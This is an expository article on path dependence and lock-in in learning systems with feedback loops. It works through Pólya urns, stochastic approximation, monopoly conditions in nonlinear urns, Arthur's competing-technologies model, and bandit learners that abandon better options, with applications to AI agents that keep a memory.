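# Path dependence and lock-in in AI systems that learn from their own outputs

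## Feedback loops, chance and the Pólya urn

Many AI systems learn from data they helped produce. A recommender learns from clicks on the items it showed, and a lender's model learns from repayments on the loans it approved. An agent built on a language model may write notes after one task and read them before the next. Two copies of such a system can start out identical and end up behaving differently, because a small accident early on changes the data one copy learns from next. Economists call a process path-dependent when such accidents shape its long-run outcome, and they call it lock-in when that outcome becomes permanent or nearly so. Much of the mathematics comes from probability theory, where researchers have studied the same question for over a century using imaginary urns of coloured balls.

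In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Ye, Li and colleagues at Salesforce's AI research group tested web-browsing agents that keep a written memory of past tasks. They ran each agent three times with the same model and the same tasks in the same order. On 180 tasks involving GitLab, a site for hosting code, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 percentage points when the agent had no memory, and by 7.8 points when it kept one using a method called ReasoningBank. Across 24 combinations of method and task set, memory increased the spread between runs in 17. The largest gap, 10.4 points, amounts to only five tasks in a set of 48, and three runs are few for measuring a spread. Still, the overall direction is consistent with the mechanism Ye and colleagues propose, in which early luck compounds because what an agent writes down depends on how its earlier tasks happened to go.

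The initial accident can be tiny. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on the same coding task, both at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always pick the most likely next token (a word or fragment of a word). The runs matched for 93 tokens, then diverged and ended very differently. In a system with memory, the effects of such an accident carry over into the next task instead of ending with the current one.

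### The loop of output, data and update

A feedback loop has three steps. The system produces an output, such as a decision, a ranking or a piece of text. The output affects which data are created or recorded. The system then updates on those data and produces its next output. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) borrows the engineering terms "open loop", in which information flows one way, and "closed loop", in which the output returns as an input.

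A system that retrains is in a closed loop only if its outputs affect the data it later learns from. A weather model that retrains every night on fresh measurements is open, because its forecasts do not change the weather or the choice of what to measure. A hiring model is closed if its data on skills come only from people the company hired, and a lending model is closed if its repayment data come only from people who got a loan. Software that directs police patrols raises the same problem. The output can also change what the system later measures. If a lender charges an applicant more because of a poor risk score, the higher charge makes default more likely, and a default then enters the data as confirmation of the score.

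Feedback loops need not be harmful. Engineers build them on purpose, and Pagan and colleagues found that loops in automated decisions can reduce a bias as well as preserve or amplify it. Much depends on whether the feedback is negative or positive. The textbook *Finite Markov chains and Monte-Carlo Methods* (2025) illustrates negative feedback with two containers that share a fixed number of balls. Each step moves one randomly chosen ball to the other container, so the fuller container is more likely to lose a ball and imbalances tend to shrink. Under positive feedback, growth in one direction makes further growth in that direction more likely. The rule that makes an outcome more likely to occur again once it has occurred is called reinforcement, and its exact form matters a great deal.

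### Path dependence, lock-in and ergodicity

A process is path-dependent if its long-run outcome depends on chance events along the way, and not only on its rules. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the best-known example, the typewriter keyboard. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY typewriters, and rival layouts were coming to market. Then touch typing arrived, and its first teachers happened to use QWERTY. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, new typists learned the layout that offices had, and by the mid-1890s QWERTY was the industry standard.

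In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) cautions that the next outcome of a process can depend on history even when its long-run behavior does not. If an urn gains a black ball after every red draw and a red ball after every black one, each draw depends on the draws before it, yet the mix approaches half and half in every run. Page also reserves "path dependence" for processes in which the order of past events matters, and uses "phat dependence" (an anagram of "path") when only how often each outcome occurred matters. For learning systems, a wider sense of "path dependence" that covers both cases is more useful, because operators want to know whether a rerun would have ended differently, and chance can affect the counts as much as the order.

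A process is locked in when the probability that it will leave its current state is zero, or when it would leave so slowly that the state is permanent in practice. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) adds that the winning option in a market need not be the best one, and that ordinary taxes or subsidies may fail to displace it.

The word "ergodic" has two common meanings, and writers switch between them. In physics and statistics, a process is ergodic when the average over one long run equals the average over many runs. Elsewhere, the word means that the starting point eventually stops mattering. A process can meet either definition without meeting the other. Suppose robots work in two sealed rooms. All the robots that start in the left room have the same long-run experience, so the average over one of their runs equals the average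 over many, but the starting room always matters because no robot can leave it. Now suppose that each robot, wherever it starts, tosses a coin on its first day and moves permanently into the room the coin selects. The starting point no longer matters, but one long run reflects only one room, while the average over many runs reflects both.

For feedback loops, it is useful to define an ergodic process as one whose long-run statistical behaviour is the same from every starting point and in every run. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives a test for market shares: the process is ergodic if the gap between the shares in two runs with different small accidents goes to zero with probability one. Page states the standard conditions that together guarantee a single long-run distribution: a finite number of states, fixed rules for moving between them, and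 some route, however unlikely, from every state to every other. A system that learns from an ever-growing record fails the first condition, so path dependence is possible but not guaranteed.

### The Pólya urn

An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this forever. George Pólya published the model in 1923, partly to describe the spread of infectious disease, according to Pemantle (2007) in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*. *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* (Mailler, 2023) traces the first study of the model to Markov in 1906. In an AI system that learns from its own outputs, the draw corresponds to an output, the extra ball to new data, and the changed mix to the updated system.

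If the first draw is red, the urn holds two reds and one black, and the next draw is red with probability 2/3. The lecture notes *Stochastic Processes and Financial Mathematics* show that the expected share of red after that next draw is still 2/3, because the share rises to 3/4 with probability 2/3 and falls to 2/4 with probability 1/3. The expected share also equals the current share at every later step, a property that makes the share of red a martingale. Reinforcement in this urn is neutral, meaning exactly in proportion to current share, so red's lead tends neither to grow nor to shrink back towards half and half.

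In the long run, the share settles at a value determined by chance. Mailler plots ten simulated urns, and each line fluctuates for a while before flattening out at its own height. Formally, the share converges almost surely, which means that in any given run it approaches some fixed number with probability one. This is a stronger claim than saying that the distribution across many runs becomes stable, because a histogram of a thousand urns could keep its shape even if the share in each urn kept changing forever.

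In an urn that starts with one red and one black ball, the sequence red, red, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Red, black, red and black, red, red each have probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The denominators are always 2, 3 and 4 because the urn grows by one ball per draw. The numerators are 1 and 2 for the two reds and 1 for the black, in whatever order they come up. The probability of a sequence therefore depends on how many reds it contains and not on their order, a property called exchangeability. Together, the three orderings have probability 1/4. Three reds in a row also have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, so by symmetry all four possible numbers of reds, from 0 to 3, are equally likely. After n draws, each of the n + 1 possible numbers of reds has probability 1/(n + 1).

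Exchangeability also explains why every run settles. Bruno de Finetti proved that an endless exchangeable sequence of two colours behaves exactly as if someone had first picked a probability at random and then drawn every colour independently with that probability. In independent draws with a fixed probability of red, the share of red converges to that probability, so the urn's share of red must converge too, and its limit is the randomly picked probability. With one ball of each colour at the start, that limit is uniform on [0,1], so an urn is as likely to settle between 0 and 10% red as between 45% and 55%.

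If the urn starts with a red balls and b black ones, the limiting share of red follows the Beta(a,b) distribution, whose density at x is proportional to x^(a−1) × (1−x)^(b−1). This distribution is uniform when a = b = 1. A larger starting stock makes the limit more predictable. With 50 balls of each colour, its standard deviation is about 5 percentage points, against 29 points with one of each. The effect depends on how large the starting stock is relative to the number of balls added per draw. Random's *Pólya's Urn Process*, a chapter of an online probability textbook, covers the version in which each draw adds c balls and the limit follows Beta(a/c, b/c). An urn that starts with 50 of each colour and gains 50 per draw is therefore as unpredictable as one that starts with one of each and gains one per draw.

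The Pólya urn fails both tests of ergodicity because runs from the same start end in different places, and the odds of each ending depend on the balls in the urn at the start. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) treats it as a basic example of a non-ergodic process, one in which early random events determine where a single run ends.

The same rule describes a learner estimating a coin's bias. After n draws with k reds, the share of red in the urn is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is also Laplace's rule of succession, the classical estimate of the bias after k heads in n tosses, starting with no knowledge of it. If the learner watches a real coin, the estimate converges to the coin's bias. If the learner instead generates each toss itself, using its current estimate as the chance of heads, it behaves as a Pólya urn. The estimate still converges and the tosses look like those of a real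 coin, but there is no real coin whose bias it measures. *Inferring cumulative advantage from longitudinal records* (2023) proves a general version of this equivalence. For every path-dependent model, there is a model with fixed underlying "talent" that makes the same predictions about such records, and vice versa.

### How much the early draws settle

For the urn that starts with one ball of each colour, the limit has variance 1/12 across runs, the variance of any uniform variable on [0,1]. The first n draws account for a definite part of that. By the formula in Random, the number of reds in n draws has variance n(n + 2)/12. The urn then holds n + 2 balls, so dividing by (n + 2)² gives the variance of the share of red at that point, n/(12(n + 2)). Because the expected future share always equals the present one, the total variance splits cleanly into what the first n draws have contributed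 and what later draws will add. The part already settled is

n/(12(n + 2)) ÷ 1/12 = n/(n + 2).

The first draw accounts for a third of the variance in the final share, the first two for half, the first ten for 83%, and the first 98 for 98%. Because variance is a squared quantity, the last figure somewhat overstates how well an observer could predict the final share. After 98 draws, the share will typically still move by about 4 percentage points before it settles.

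Drawing continues indefinitely and a reversal is always possible, but later draws have less effect because each adds one ball to a bigger urn. Forcing the first draw to be red instead of black raises the expected long-run share of reds from 1/3 to 2/3. Doing the same to the thousandth draw raises it by 1/1002, about a tenth of a percentage point. Undoing an imbalance by hand also takes more balls as the urn grows. An urn with 60 reds among 100 balls needs 20 more black balls to return to an even mix, while one with 6,000 reds among 10,000 needs 2,000.

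The strong influence of early draws is consistent with exchangeability, under which order makes no difference. Once the record is complete, an early red counts the same as a late one, and draws 1,001 to 1,010, taken on their own, predict the limit exactly as well as the first ten do. Early draws have a greater causal effect because they shift the odds of everything that follows, whereas late draws mostly reflect a mix that already exists.

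### Four outcomes of a loop

Pólya's urn has no correct answer, but real systems usually have one, such as the true repayment rate or the better of two products. A feedback loop can fail to find that answer in several ways, which need different remedies. Small changes to the urn's rule produce each kind of failure.

- A limit set by chance. Every run settles, but it can settle anywhere in a continuous range, as in Pólya's urn.
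- A chance choice among a few stable outcomes. Arthur imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may pick either side of the road. Everyone ends up on the same side, and small events decide which. The urn version draws three balls, with replacement, and adds one of the majority colour; Pemantle shows that it ends all red or all black and never at an even mix.
- A single limit that is wrong. Chance may affect the route but not the destination. Page describes an urn in which a maroon draw adds one ball of each colour, while a brown draw in period t adds 2^t brown balls, so that brown takes over in every run, however popular maroon might deserve to be. A plausible real case, from Pagan and colleagues, is a speech recogniser that works badly for non-native speakers. They stop using it, their voices vanish from its training data, and it gets worse for them. Every copy launched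 with that flaw would tend to go the same way.
- A single correct limit reached too slowly to matter. Bernard Friedman's urn adds balls of both colours at each draw, say 1,000 of the colour drawn and one of the other. That single ball is enough to bring the mix to half and half from any start. But by the rate that Pemantle reports, halving the remaining distance takes more than 10^150 times as many draws. After a million draws, the colour that came up first still fills, on average, about 98% of the urn.

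Friedman's urn is ergodic by definition but locked in for practical purposes, so a finite experiment can mislead. If many copies of a system agree on a wrong answer, chance is not the cause, and averaging the copies reproduces the error. If they disagree, averaging may help. The mean limit over many Pólya urns equals the starting share, although hardly any single urn ends there. But disagreement at one moment does not show that the copies will always disagree. The agents that Ye and colleagues tested drifted apart over one pass through a list of tasks. This is compatible with a limit set by chance, a choice among a few stable outcomes, or slow progress towards a common end. Distinguishing these possibilities requires knowing which way, if any, the process tends to move from each possible state. In Pólya's urn, the share has no tendency to rise or fall from any state.

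## How the drift of a process determines where it can settle

A process drifts when its expected next change, given its present state, is upwards or downwards. The share of one colour in Pólya's urn has no drift, but almost any other rule for adding balls creates one. The share can then settle only where the drift is zero, and how steeply the drift changes around that point determines how long settling takes.

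### From an urn to a differential equation

Take an urn with n balls, of which a share X(n) is red. Each step adds one ball, red with probability f(X(n)) and black otherwise. Pólya's urn is the case f(x) = x. A red ball raises the share by (1 − X(n))/(n + 1) and a black one lowers it by X(n)/(n + 1), so the expected change is

[f(X(n)) × (1 − X(n)) − (1 − f(X(n))) × X(n)] / (n + 1) = [f(X(n)) − X(n)] / (n + 1).

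The numerator on the right is the drift function, F(x) = f(x) − x. The actual change differs from the expected one by a random amount that averages zero. Writing n for n + 1, which makes no difference in the long run, gives

X(n+1) − X(n) = (1/n) × (F(X(n)) + noise).

Mathematicians call a process of this form a stochastic approximation. According to *Quantitative limit theorems for generalized Pólya urns* (2026), the idea dates from the 1950s, when Robbins, Monro and others wanted to find where a function equals zero using noisy measurements of it. Although urns were not designed for this purpose, their updates amount to the same search for a zero of F.

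The factor 1/n treats drift and noise differently. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so a steady drift can move the share any distance, however late it starts. Noise partly cancels, and its variance adds up in squares: 1/n² + 1/(n+1)² + ... comes to only about 1/n. All the noise after the nth ball, taken together, therefore has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is half a percentage point at 10,000 balls. Late in a run the drift dominates, and the share closely follows a solution of the differential equation

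dX/dt = F(X).

Each draw advances the time t in this equation by 1/n, so t grows like the natural logarithm of n. Going from 100 balls to 272 takes as much of this time as going from a million to 2.72 million, so even a moderate drift can take an enormous number of draws to have its effect. The mathematician Michel Benaïm and his colleagues made the link with the equation precise. As Pemantle explains, over any fixed stretch of t, the largest gap between the urn's path and the solution starting from the same point goes to zero.

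How well the equation predicts a single run depends on how many balls the urn starts with. According to *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025), the starting share and the equation together determine the rest of the path if the urn starts with many balls, but early noise determines which solution the path follows if it starts with only a few.

Franchini also uses the equation in reverse to recover the rule f from the path. If the share of red balls rises from 60% to 61% while the urn grows by a tenth, about 71% of the new balls must have been red, so f(0.6) is roughly 0.7. This method recovers f only at the shares the path passes through, so a path that stays at one share gives only one point of f.

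### Which points the share can reach

Hill, Lane and Sudderth (1980), in *A Strong Law for Some Generalized Urn Processes*, proved that if f is continuous, the share converges with probability one to a point where F is zero. If the drift is negative throughout an interval and never weaker than some fixed amount, the share must leave through the lower end, because the remaining drift has no limit in total, whereas the remaining noise does. From some draw onwards, the noise is too weak to bring the share back. Every point with nonzero drift lies in such an interval, or in one where the drift is positive and the same argument applies in reverse.

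A zero of the drift F is stable if F changes from positive to negative there as the share increases, because the drift then pushes the share back from both sides. It is unstable if F changes from negative to positive. Hill and colleagues showed that, provided f stays strictly between 0 and 1, the share has a positive probability of converging to a zero where the slope of f is below 1, which makes the zero stable, and probability 0 of converging to one where the slope is above 1. The share can converge to a stable point because any finite sequence of colours can occur, so chance can bring the share close to that point, and if this happens late enough, the remaining noise may never move it away again.

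The zeros of the drift F therefore determine what kind of outcome a loop has. If F has only one zero and it is stable, every run converges to the same limit. If F has several stable zeros, chance determines which one a run reaches. If F is zero along a whole interval, runs can settle anywhere in a continuous range of limits. The theorem does not guarantee that a stable point is correct.

Unstable points are harder to rule out because the drift there is zero, so a process without noise could stay at one forever. Pemantle's proof uses noise to rule them out. At any draw n, later noise has at least some fixed positive probability of pushing the share a distance of order 1/√n away from the unstable point. The drift then carries the share further away. The remaining noise is also of order 1/√n, so it has at least some fixed positive probability of failing to bring the share back. The probability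 of escape therefore stays above a fixed positive value, whereas it would fall to zero in a run that converged to the point.

The argument requires noise to persist near the unstable point, but the noise may vanish at the ends of the range. If f(0) = 0, an urn with no red balls never gains one, so zero is an absorbing state even if the drift is upwards at every share just above it.

Sometimes F touches zero at a point p without crossing it. Suppose the drift is upwards on both sides of p. The share can approach p from below, but if noise carries it past p, the drift moves it further away. Pemantle showed in *When are touchpoints limits for generalized Pólya urns?* (1991) that whether the share can settle at p depends on the ratio F(x)/(p − x) just below p. It can settle there if the ratio tends to a value under 1/2, but not if the value is over 1/2. With a ratio of k, the drift shrinks the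 distance to p as n^(−k), while the remaining noise shrinks as n^(−1/2). If k is under 1/2, the distance shrinks more slowly than the noise, so the share can stay too far below p for the noise to carry it past.

With three or more colours, the drift has a direction as well as a size, and it can circulate. In Benaïm's theory, the states that a run keeps revisiting form a connected set that solutions of the differential equation could travel around with arbitrarily small nudges. This set may be a single point or a closed cycle, so the mix of colours need not settle. Cycles are impossible if some quantity always falls along the solutions, as height does for a ball rolling downhill. As with two colours, the process has a positive probability of converging to any attractor within reach and, given enough noise, zero probability of converging to an unstable point or cycle.

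### How steepness sets the speed

For Friedman's urn with additions of 1,000 and one, the drift function at a share x of red is

F(x) = (1 − 2x)/1001.

The drift is zero only at one half, which is stable, but the slope there is only −2/1001. Under the differential equation, a deviation from one half therefore shrinks as e^(−2t/1001), which equals n^(−2/1001), or about n^(−0.002). Halving the deviation takes 2^500.5 times as many draws. Between the millionth draw and the trillionth, it shrinks by less than 3%.

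The same calculation works near any stable point. If F has slope −k there, a deviation shrinks as n^(−k), and halving it takes 2^(1/k) times as many draws. Adding 100 balls of the other colour instead of one raises k to 0.18 and lowers the multiple to about 45. Both urns are ergodic and have the same limit, but only the urn with 100 added balls gets noticeably closer to it within any realistic run.

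Noise sets a second threshold, at k = 1/2. When k is above 1/2, the effect of early draws fades faster than n^(−1/2), and the deviation late in a run comes mostly from recent noise. When k is below 1/2, the early draws dominate. David Freedman proved in 1965, as Pemantle recounts, that the deviation divided by n^(−k) then converges to a random nonzero value. The share still approaches one half in every run, but the early draws determine which side it approaches from and how far away it remains at any late stage. Friedman's urn is at the threshold when it adds three times as many balls of the drawn colour as of the other.

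Until recently, much of this theory described only the limit. Pemantle noted in 2007 that nobody had worked out how quickly the probability of being a given distance from the limit decreases over time. *Quantitative limit theorems for generalized Pólya urns* derives explicit rates of convergence, both for single runs and for the average squared error, from how fast the step sizes and their squares add up.

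### The majority urn

In the urn that adds a ball of the majority colour among three draws, a share x of red gives red a majority with probability

f(x) = x³ + 3x²(1 − x) = 3x² − 2x³,

so F(x) = x(1 − x)(2x − 1). At 60% red, the next ball is red with probability 64.8%. The drift is negative below one half and positive above it. One half is therefore unstable, and every run ends at 0 or 1. Close to 0, the probability of adding a red ball is roughly 3x², and x itself falls as 1/n once red balls become rare. Those probabilities have a finite sum, so the losing colour gains only finitely many balls.

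Franchini describes a version in which each customer asks three earlier customers what they chose, then follows the majority with probability p and does the opposite otherwise. The slope of F at one half is 1.5 × (2p − 1) − 1, which is zero at p = 5/6. One half is the only limit when p is below 5/6. Above 5/6, it is unstable and two other shares are stable.

| Probability of following the majority | Small deviation from one half | Long-run share of red |
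|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | shrinks as n^(−0.4), halving when draws increase 5.7 times | 50% |
| 0.8 | shrinks as n^(−0.1), halving when draws increase 1,024 times | 50% |
| 0.9 | grows as n^0.2, doubling when draws increase 32 times | 15% or 85% |
| 1 | grows as n^0.5, doubling when draws increase 4 times | 0% or 100% |

A small change in behaviour thus separates an ergodic process from a path-dependent one, and the two are hard to tell apart from data. When the number of draws increases tenfold, a small deviation from one half shrinks to 79% of its size at p = 0.8 and grows to 158% at p = 0.9. An observer who cannot extend the run that far sees shares scattered around one half in both cases.

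Runs also take a long time to leave intermediate shares. Franchini (2025) proved in *Large deviations for generalized Pólya urns with nonbinary increments* that, for urns in which f stays strictly between 0 and 1, shares outside the range from the lowest zero of F to the highest become exponentially unlikely as the number of draws grows, whereas shares inside that range do not. At p = 0.9, the proportion of runs still close to one half falls roughly as n^(−0.2), so halving it takes about 32 times as many draws. Finding some copies of a system at an intermediate value after a long run is therefore weak evidence that the value is stable.

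### Monopoly and Rubin's clocks

Some rules depend on the number of balls of each colour and not directly on the share. Suppose that a colour with k balls has draw weight k², that the next draw picks a colour with probability proportional to its weight, and that the urn then gains one ball of that colour. It starts with one ball of each. After the first draw the leader has two balls to one, and its chance of winning again is 4/5. If it does, its next chance is 9/10, then 16/17. The probability that it wins every later draw is the product of k²/(k² + 1) over all k from 2 upwards. A classical formula for infinite products gives

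2π/sinh π ≈ 0.544.

In 54% of runs, every later draw is the same colour as the first. In Pólya's urn, where the weight is k, the corresponding product is 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × ..., which tends to zero, so the other colour is always drawn eventually.

In the remaining 46% of runs with squared weights, the colour that lost the first draw wins at least one later draw, but one of the two colours still wins every draw from some point on. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) calls this a strong monopoly and gives the exact condition for it, which goes back to the statistician Herman Rubin. If f(k) now stands for the draw weight of a colour with k balls, a strong monopoly occurs with probability one when the sum 1/f(1) + 1/f(2) + 1/f(3) + ... is finite, and with probability zero otherwise.

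Rubin's proof replaces the urn with independent clocks, one for each colour. A colour with k balls has weight f(k) and waits an exponentially distributed time with mean 1/f(k) before it gains another. The colour whose clock rings first gains the next ball, and its chance of being first is proportional to its weight, as in the urn. If the mean waiting times have a finite sum, a colour gains infinitely many balls in a finite time. The first colour to do so takes every draw from some point on, because the others have gained only finitely many balls by then, and a tie has probability zero. If the sum is infinite, every colour keeps gaining balls forever. For weights k^β, the sum is finite only when β > 1.

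A weight of k log k, which grows slightly faster than linearly, gives an intermediate case. The sum of the reciprocal weights is still infinite, so both colours are drawn infinitely often, but one colour's share tends to 100%. Gottfried and Grosskinsky call this a weak monopoly.

A colour can also hold the lead permanently without a monopoly. Iyer (2024) proved in *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* that one colour eventually leads for good if and only if the sum of 1/f(k)² is finite, without the earlier requirement that the weights stay above some positive level. For weights k^β, this happens when β > 1/2. If β is between 1/2 and 1, the shares of two colours both tend to one half, but after some draw the leader never changes. The start would therefore have no lasting effect on a system that acts on shares, but it would on one that always shows the top-ranked item.

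The final tally can be hard to predict even when feedback is strong. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (Gottfried and Großkinsky, 2024) shows that when a colour with k balls has weight k^β, with β above 1, the number of balls a losing colour collects has a heavy-tailed distribution. The probability that this number exceeds x falls in proportion to x^(1−β). With squared weights, the loser's final count is finite in every run but has an infinite mean. Weaker feedback makes the tail heavier, so an option can be chosen many times before it stops being chosen altogether.

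In a large urn, a colour with a narrow lead usually wins. Gottfried and Grosskinsky review a formula for the chance that one of two colours gains a monopoly when they start with nearly equal numbers of balls. If the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its count, the formula gives a colour with 5,058 of 10,000 balls (50.6%) about a 98% chance of monopoly.

### When one option is better

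In an otherwise neutral urn, even a slight advantage for one colour means that chance no longer affects the limit. If a red draw adds 1.01 red balls and a black draw adds one black ball, a result in Pemantle's survey implies that red's share tends to 100% in every run. But black's share shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the hundredth root of the urn's size. The urn must grow roughly 2^101-fold to halve it, so red's dominance may never become visible.

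Under stronger feedback, the better option can lose for good. If red has weight 2k² and black has weight k², with one ball of each at the start, black wins every draw in about 10% of runs. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that multiplying one colour's weights by a constant changes the odds of a strong monopoly but does not eliminate chance. A difference in how fast the weights grow has a larger effect. If one colour's weights meet Rubin's condition and the other's do not, the first takes the monopoly with probability one, whatever the early draws. A weight of k^1.1 beats a weight of 1,000k, even though it is smaller until k reaches 10^30.

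Arthur studied the same conflict between merit and early luck in a market for two technologies, A and B. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to naturally prefer A or B. Each earlier adopter of a technology makes it more valuable to later ones, for instance because use leads to improvements. Suppose a natural preference is worth 9.5 units and each earlier adopter adds one. Adopters then follow their own preferences until one technology leads by 10, when even those who naturally prefer the other find the leader more valuable. From then on, every adopter chooses the leader.

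Before lock-in, each new adopter moves A's lead over B up or down by one with equal probability. If lock-in occurs when either technology leads by 10, it takes 100 adopters on average. If B's natural supporters had weaker preferences and would switch once A led by 5, A would win with probability 10/15, or two thirds. Because adopters arrive in random order, the technology that most of them naturally prefer can also lose. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a short treatment of the model as a Markov chain, gives a formula for unequal numbers of the two types. If 55% of adopters naturally prefer A and both thresholds are at 10, A still loses in about 12% of runs.

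Lock-in becomes harder to reverse as adoption continues. When A's lead reaches 10, a subsidy to B of just over half a unit would win back B's natural supporters. After another 1,000 adopters, the subsidy would have to exceed 1,000 units.

Arthur compares this case with diminishing returns, where each adopter makes a technology less attractive to the next, perhaps by driving up the price of its inputs. The thresholds then push the lead back instead of trapping it, so both shares tend to one half in every run. Increasing returns that level off can also let two technologies coexist, since the leader's advantage may stop growing before it overrides anyone's preference.

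A process can settle on a bad outcome without any randomness. Suppose that all adopters are alike, that option A is worth 10 units plus one for each earlier adopter, and that option B is worth 9 plus two for each. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A worth even more to the second, so everyone chooses A in every rerun. After ten adopters, A is worth 20 to the next one, whereas B would have been worth 29 if the first ten had chosen it instead.

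### Step size and lock-in probability

An urn's steps shrink as it fills, but in other learning systems designers choose the step sizes, and the theory covers many choices besides 1/n. The standard conditions are that the step sizes have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum. If the step sizes themselves have a finite sum, as with 1/n², the total drift can be too small to bring the share to a stable point, and the process settles elsewhere.

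Under the standard conditions, shrinking steps make a choice between stable points permanent. Suppose the share is near a stable point and can leave only by crossing a band of width δ in which the drift pushes it back. The accumulated noise must then reach at least δ. For an urn with n balls, Kolmogorov's inequality, a standard bound on accumulated noise, puts the probability that this ever happens at no more than 1/(nδ²). For a band 10 percentage points wide, that is at most 1% at 10,000 balls and 0.01% at a million.

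The engineer Vivek Borkar uses the term "lock-in probability" for the chance that a process already in the region around a stable point converges to it. *A Concentration Bound for Stochastic Approximation via Alekseev's Formula* (2015) estimates how long such a process takes to come within a chosen distance of the stable point, and how likely it is to stay within that distance after that. Such bounds quantify the informal idea that a system is locked in, but calculating them requires knowledge of the drift, which an outside observer rarely has.

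With constant steps, the estimate never stops fluctuating. Suppose a system moves its estimate 1% of the way towards each new observation, so that old data gradually lose their influence. Under the majority rule with p = 0.9, the estimate spends long periods near 15% or 85%, but occasionally a run of unlikely observations carries it past one half into the other region. By a standard approximation for rare escapes, the average wait is around a million steps. If the system moves only 0.5% of the way each time, the wait is around a billion steps, because it grows exponentially as the step shrinks. An urn with 100 balls also takes steps of about 1%, but after a million draws its steps are ten thousand times smaller, and crossing to the other region is practically impossible.

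Constant steps are thus one way to make a loop forget its starting point, but they work only if noise persists at the stable points. Under neutral reinforcement, where the drift is always zero, they lead to lock-in instead. Pemantle's survey covers an urn that adds a varying number of balls of the drawn colour. The urn ends up entirely one colour with probability one if and only if the squared ratios of each addition to the existing stock have an infinite sum. Constant steps meet that condition. If x is the share of red and each step moves it 1% of the way towards the latest draw, the expected value of x(1 − x) halves about every 6,900 steps. Once a colour has vanished, no step size can bring it back, because a system that learns only from its own draws will never draw it again.

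## Learners that see results only for the options they choose

Many learning systems choose the option with the best recorded performance, unlike an urn, where drawing a colour makes it more likely to be drawn again regardless of merit. These systems can still lock in, because they record new results only for the options they choose. A system may drop a good option after a few unlucky results, and it then gets no further results that could correct the mistake.

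### Dropping the better option

Suppose a learner knows that a safe option succeeds half the time. A new option succeeds 60% of the time, but the learner does not know this. It tries the new option repeatedly and switches to the safe one for good as soon as the new option's observed success rate falls below one half.

Keep a score of successes minus failures. The score starts at 0, rises by one with probability 0.6 and falls by one with probability 0.4. The average is below one half exactly when the score is negative, so the learner abandons the new option when the score first reaches −1. Let q be the probability that this ever happens. Either the first trial fails, or it succeeds and the score must then fall by one twice, each time with probability q. Therefore

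q = 0.4 + 0.6q².

The solutions for q are 1 and 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If the learner never stopped, the score would rise by 0.2 per trial on average and tend to infinity, so it has some chance of never reaching −1, which rules out q = 1. The learner therefore abandons the better option for ever in two thirds of runs. Most of these mistakes come early, with 40% of all runs ending at the first trial and 54% within the first five.

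The learner's only permanent error is to reject a good option. If the new option succeeded just 40% of the time, the score would drift downwards and the learner would drop it in every run.

Studying the record again would not reveal the mistake. When the learner abandons the option, the record contains k successes and k + 1 failures, for some k. Any such sequence has probability 0.6^k × 0.4^(k+1) if the true rate is 60%, and 0.4^k × 0.6^(k+1) if it is 40%. The first probability is always two thirds of the second, so the record favours 40% however long it is, even though every entry is accurate.

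The learner is less likely to lose the better option if it waits longer before dropping it. If it waits until failures outnumber successes by ten, the probability of losing the better option is (2/3)^10, or 1.7%. But it then needs 50 trials on average, instead of five, to drop an option that succeeds only 40% of the time.

### Incomplete learning

Even a learner that plans ahead can settle on the wrong option. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a shop that can charge either of two prices and does not know how likely a customer is to buy at each. Such problems are called "bandit" problems after slot machines, with one arm for each option. The shop maximises its total profit, but values later profits less than earlier ones. It experiments only as long as the information is worth its cost, and with positive probability it settles on the worse price. Two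 shops with identical customers can therefore charge different prices indefinitely.

The same holds for the learner choosing between a safe and a new option. Suppose it initially thinks the new option's success rate is equally likely to be 60% or 40%, and it values a success 1% less for each round of delay. The optimal policy is then to give up on the new option once failures outnumber successes by six. Under that policy, the learner abandons a 60% option in (2/3)^6 of runs, or about 9%. This risk shrinks as the learner discounts the future less, but it never reaches zero while the learner discounts at all.

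David Easley and Nicholas Kiefer, and later Philippe Aghion and colleagues, extended Rothschild's finding to much wider ranges of choices. With a continuous range of prices, learning can stop even without bad luck. Suppose a seller believes that the chance of a sale at a price of p dollars is either 0.75 − 0.05p or 1.25 − 0.15p, and considers the two equally likely. The average is 1 − 0.1p, so expected revenue is highest at $5. But both formulas give a 50% chance of a sale at $5, so the seller cannot learn from sales at that price which is right. A seller who always charges the price that currently looks best therefore stays at $5 forever, although the best price is $7.50 under the first formula and about $4.17 under the second. Every run ends at the same wrong price, whereas in the two-option example only some runs, by chance, end on the wrong option.

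### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain remarked that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, not even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the hot stove effect after this behaviour and used it to explain why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change. Anyone who repeats what has worked will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias particularly affects risky options, whose early results are more often misleading, and new options, which have no long record to offset a bad start. Learners who react more slowly or have worse memories are less biased, but Denrell and March point out that they also stay longer with options that really are poor.

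Denrell later proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains even if a bad impression makes the learner try an option less often rather than avoid it completely. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and a learner tries it once more after an initial failure but three more times after an initial success. The first failure then makes up half of the final record, while the first success makes up only a quarter. The expected final average is 25% after an initial failure and 62.5% after an initial success, or 43.75% overall, which is below the true rate of 50%.

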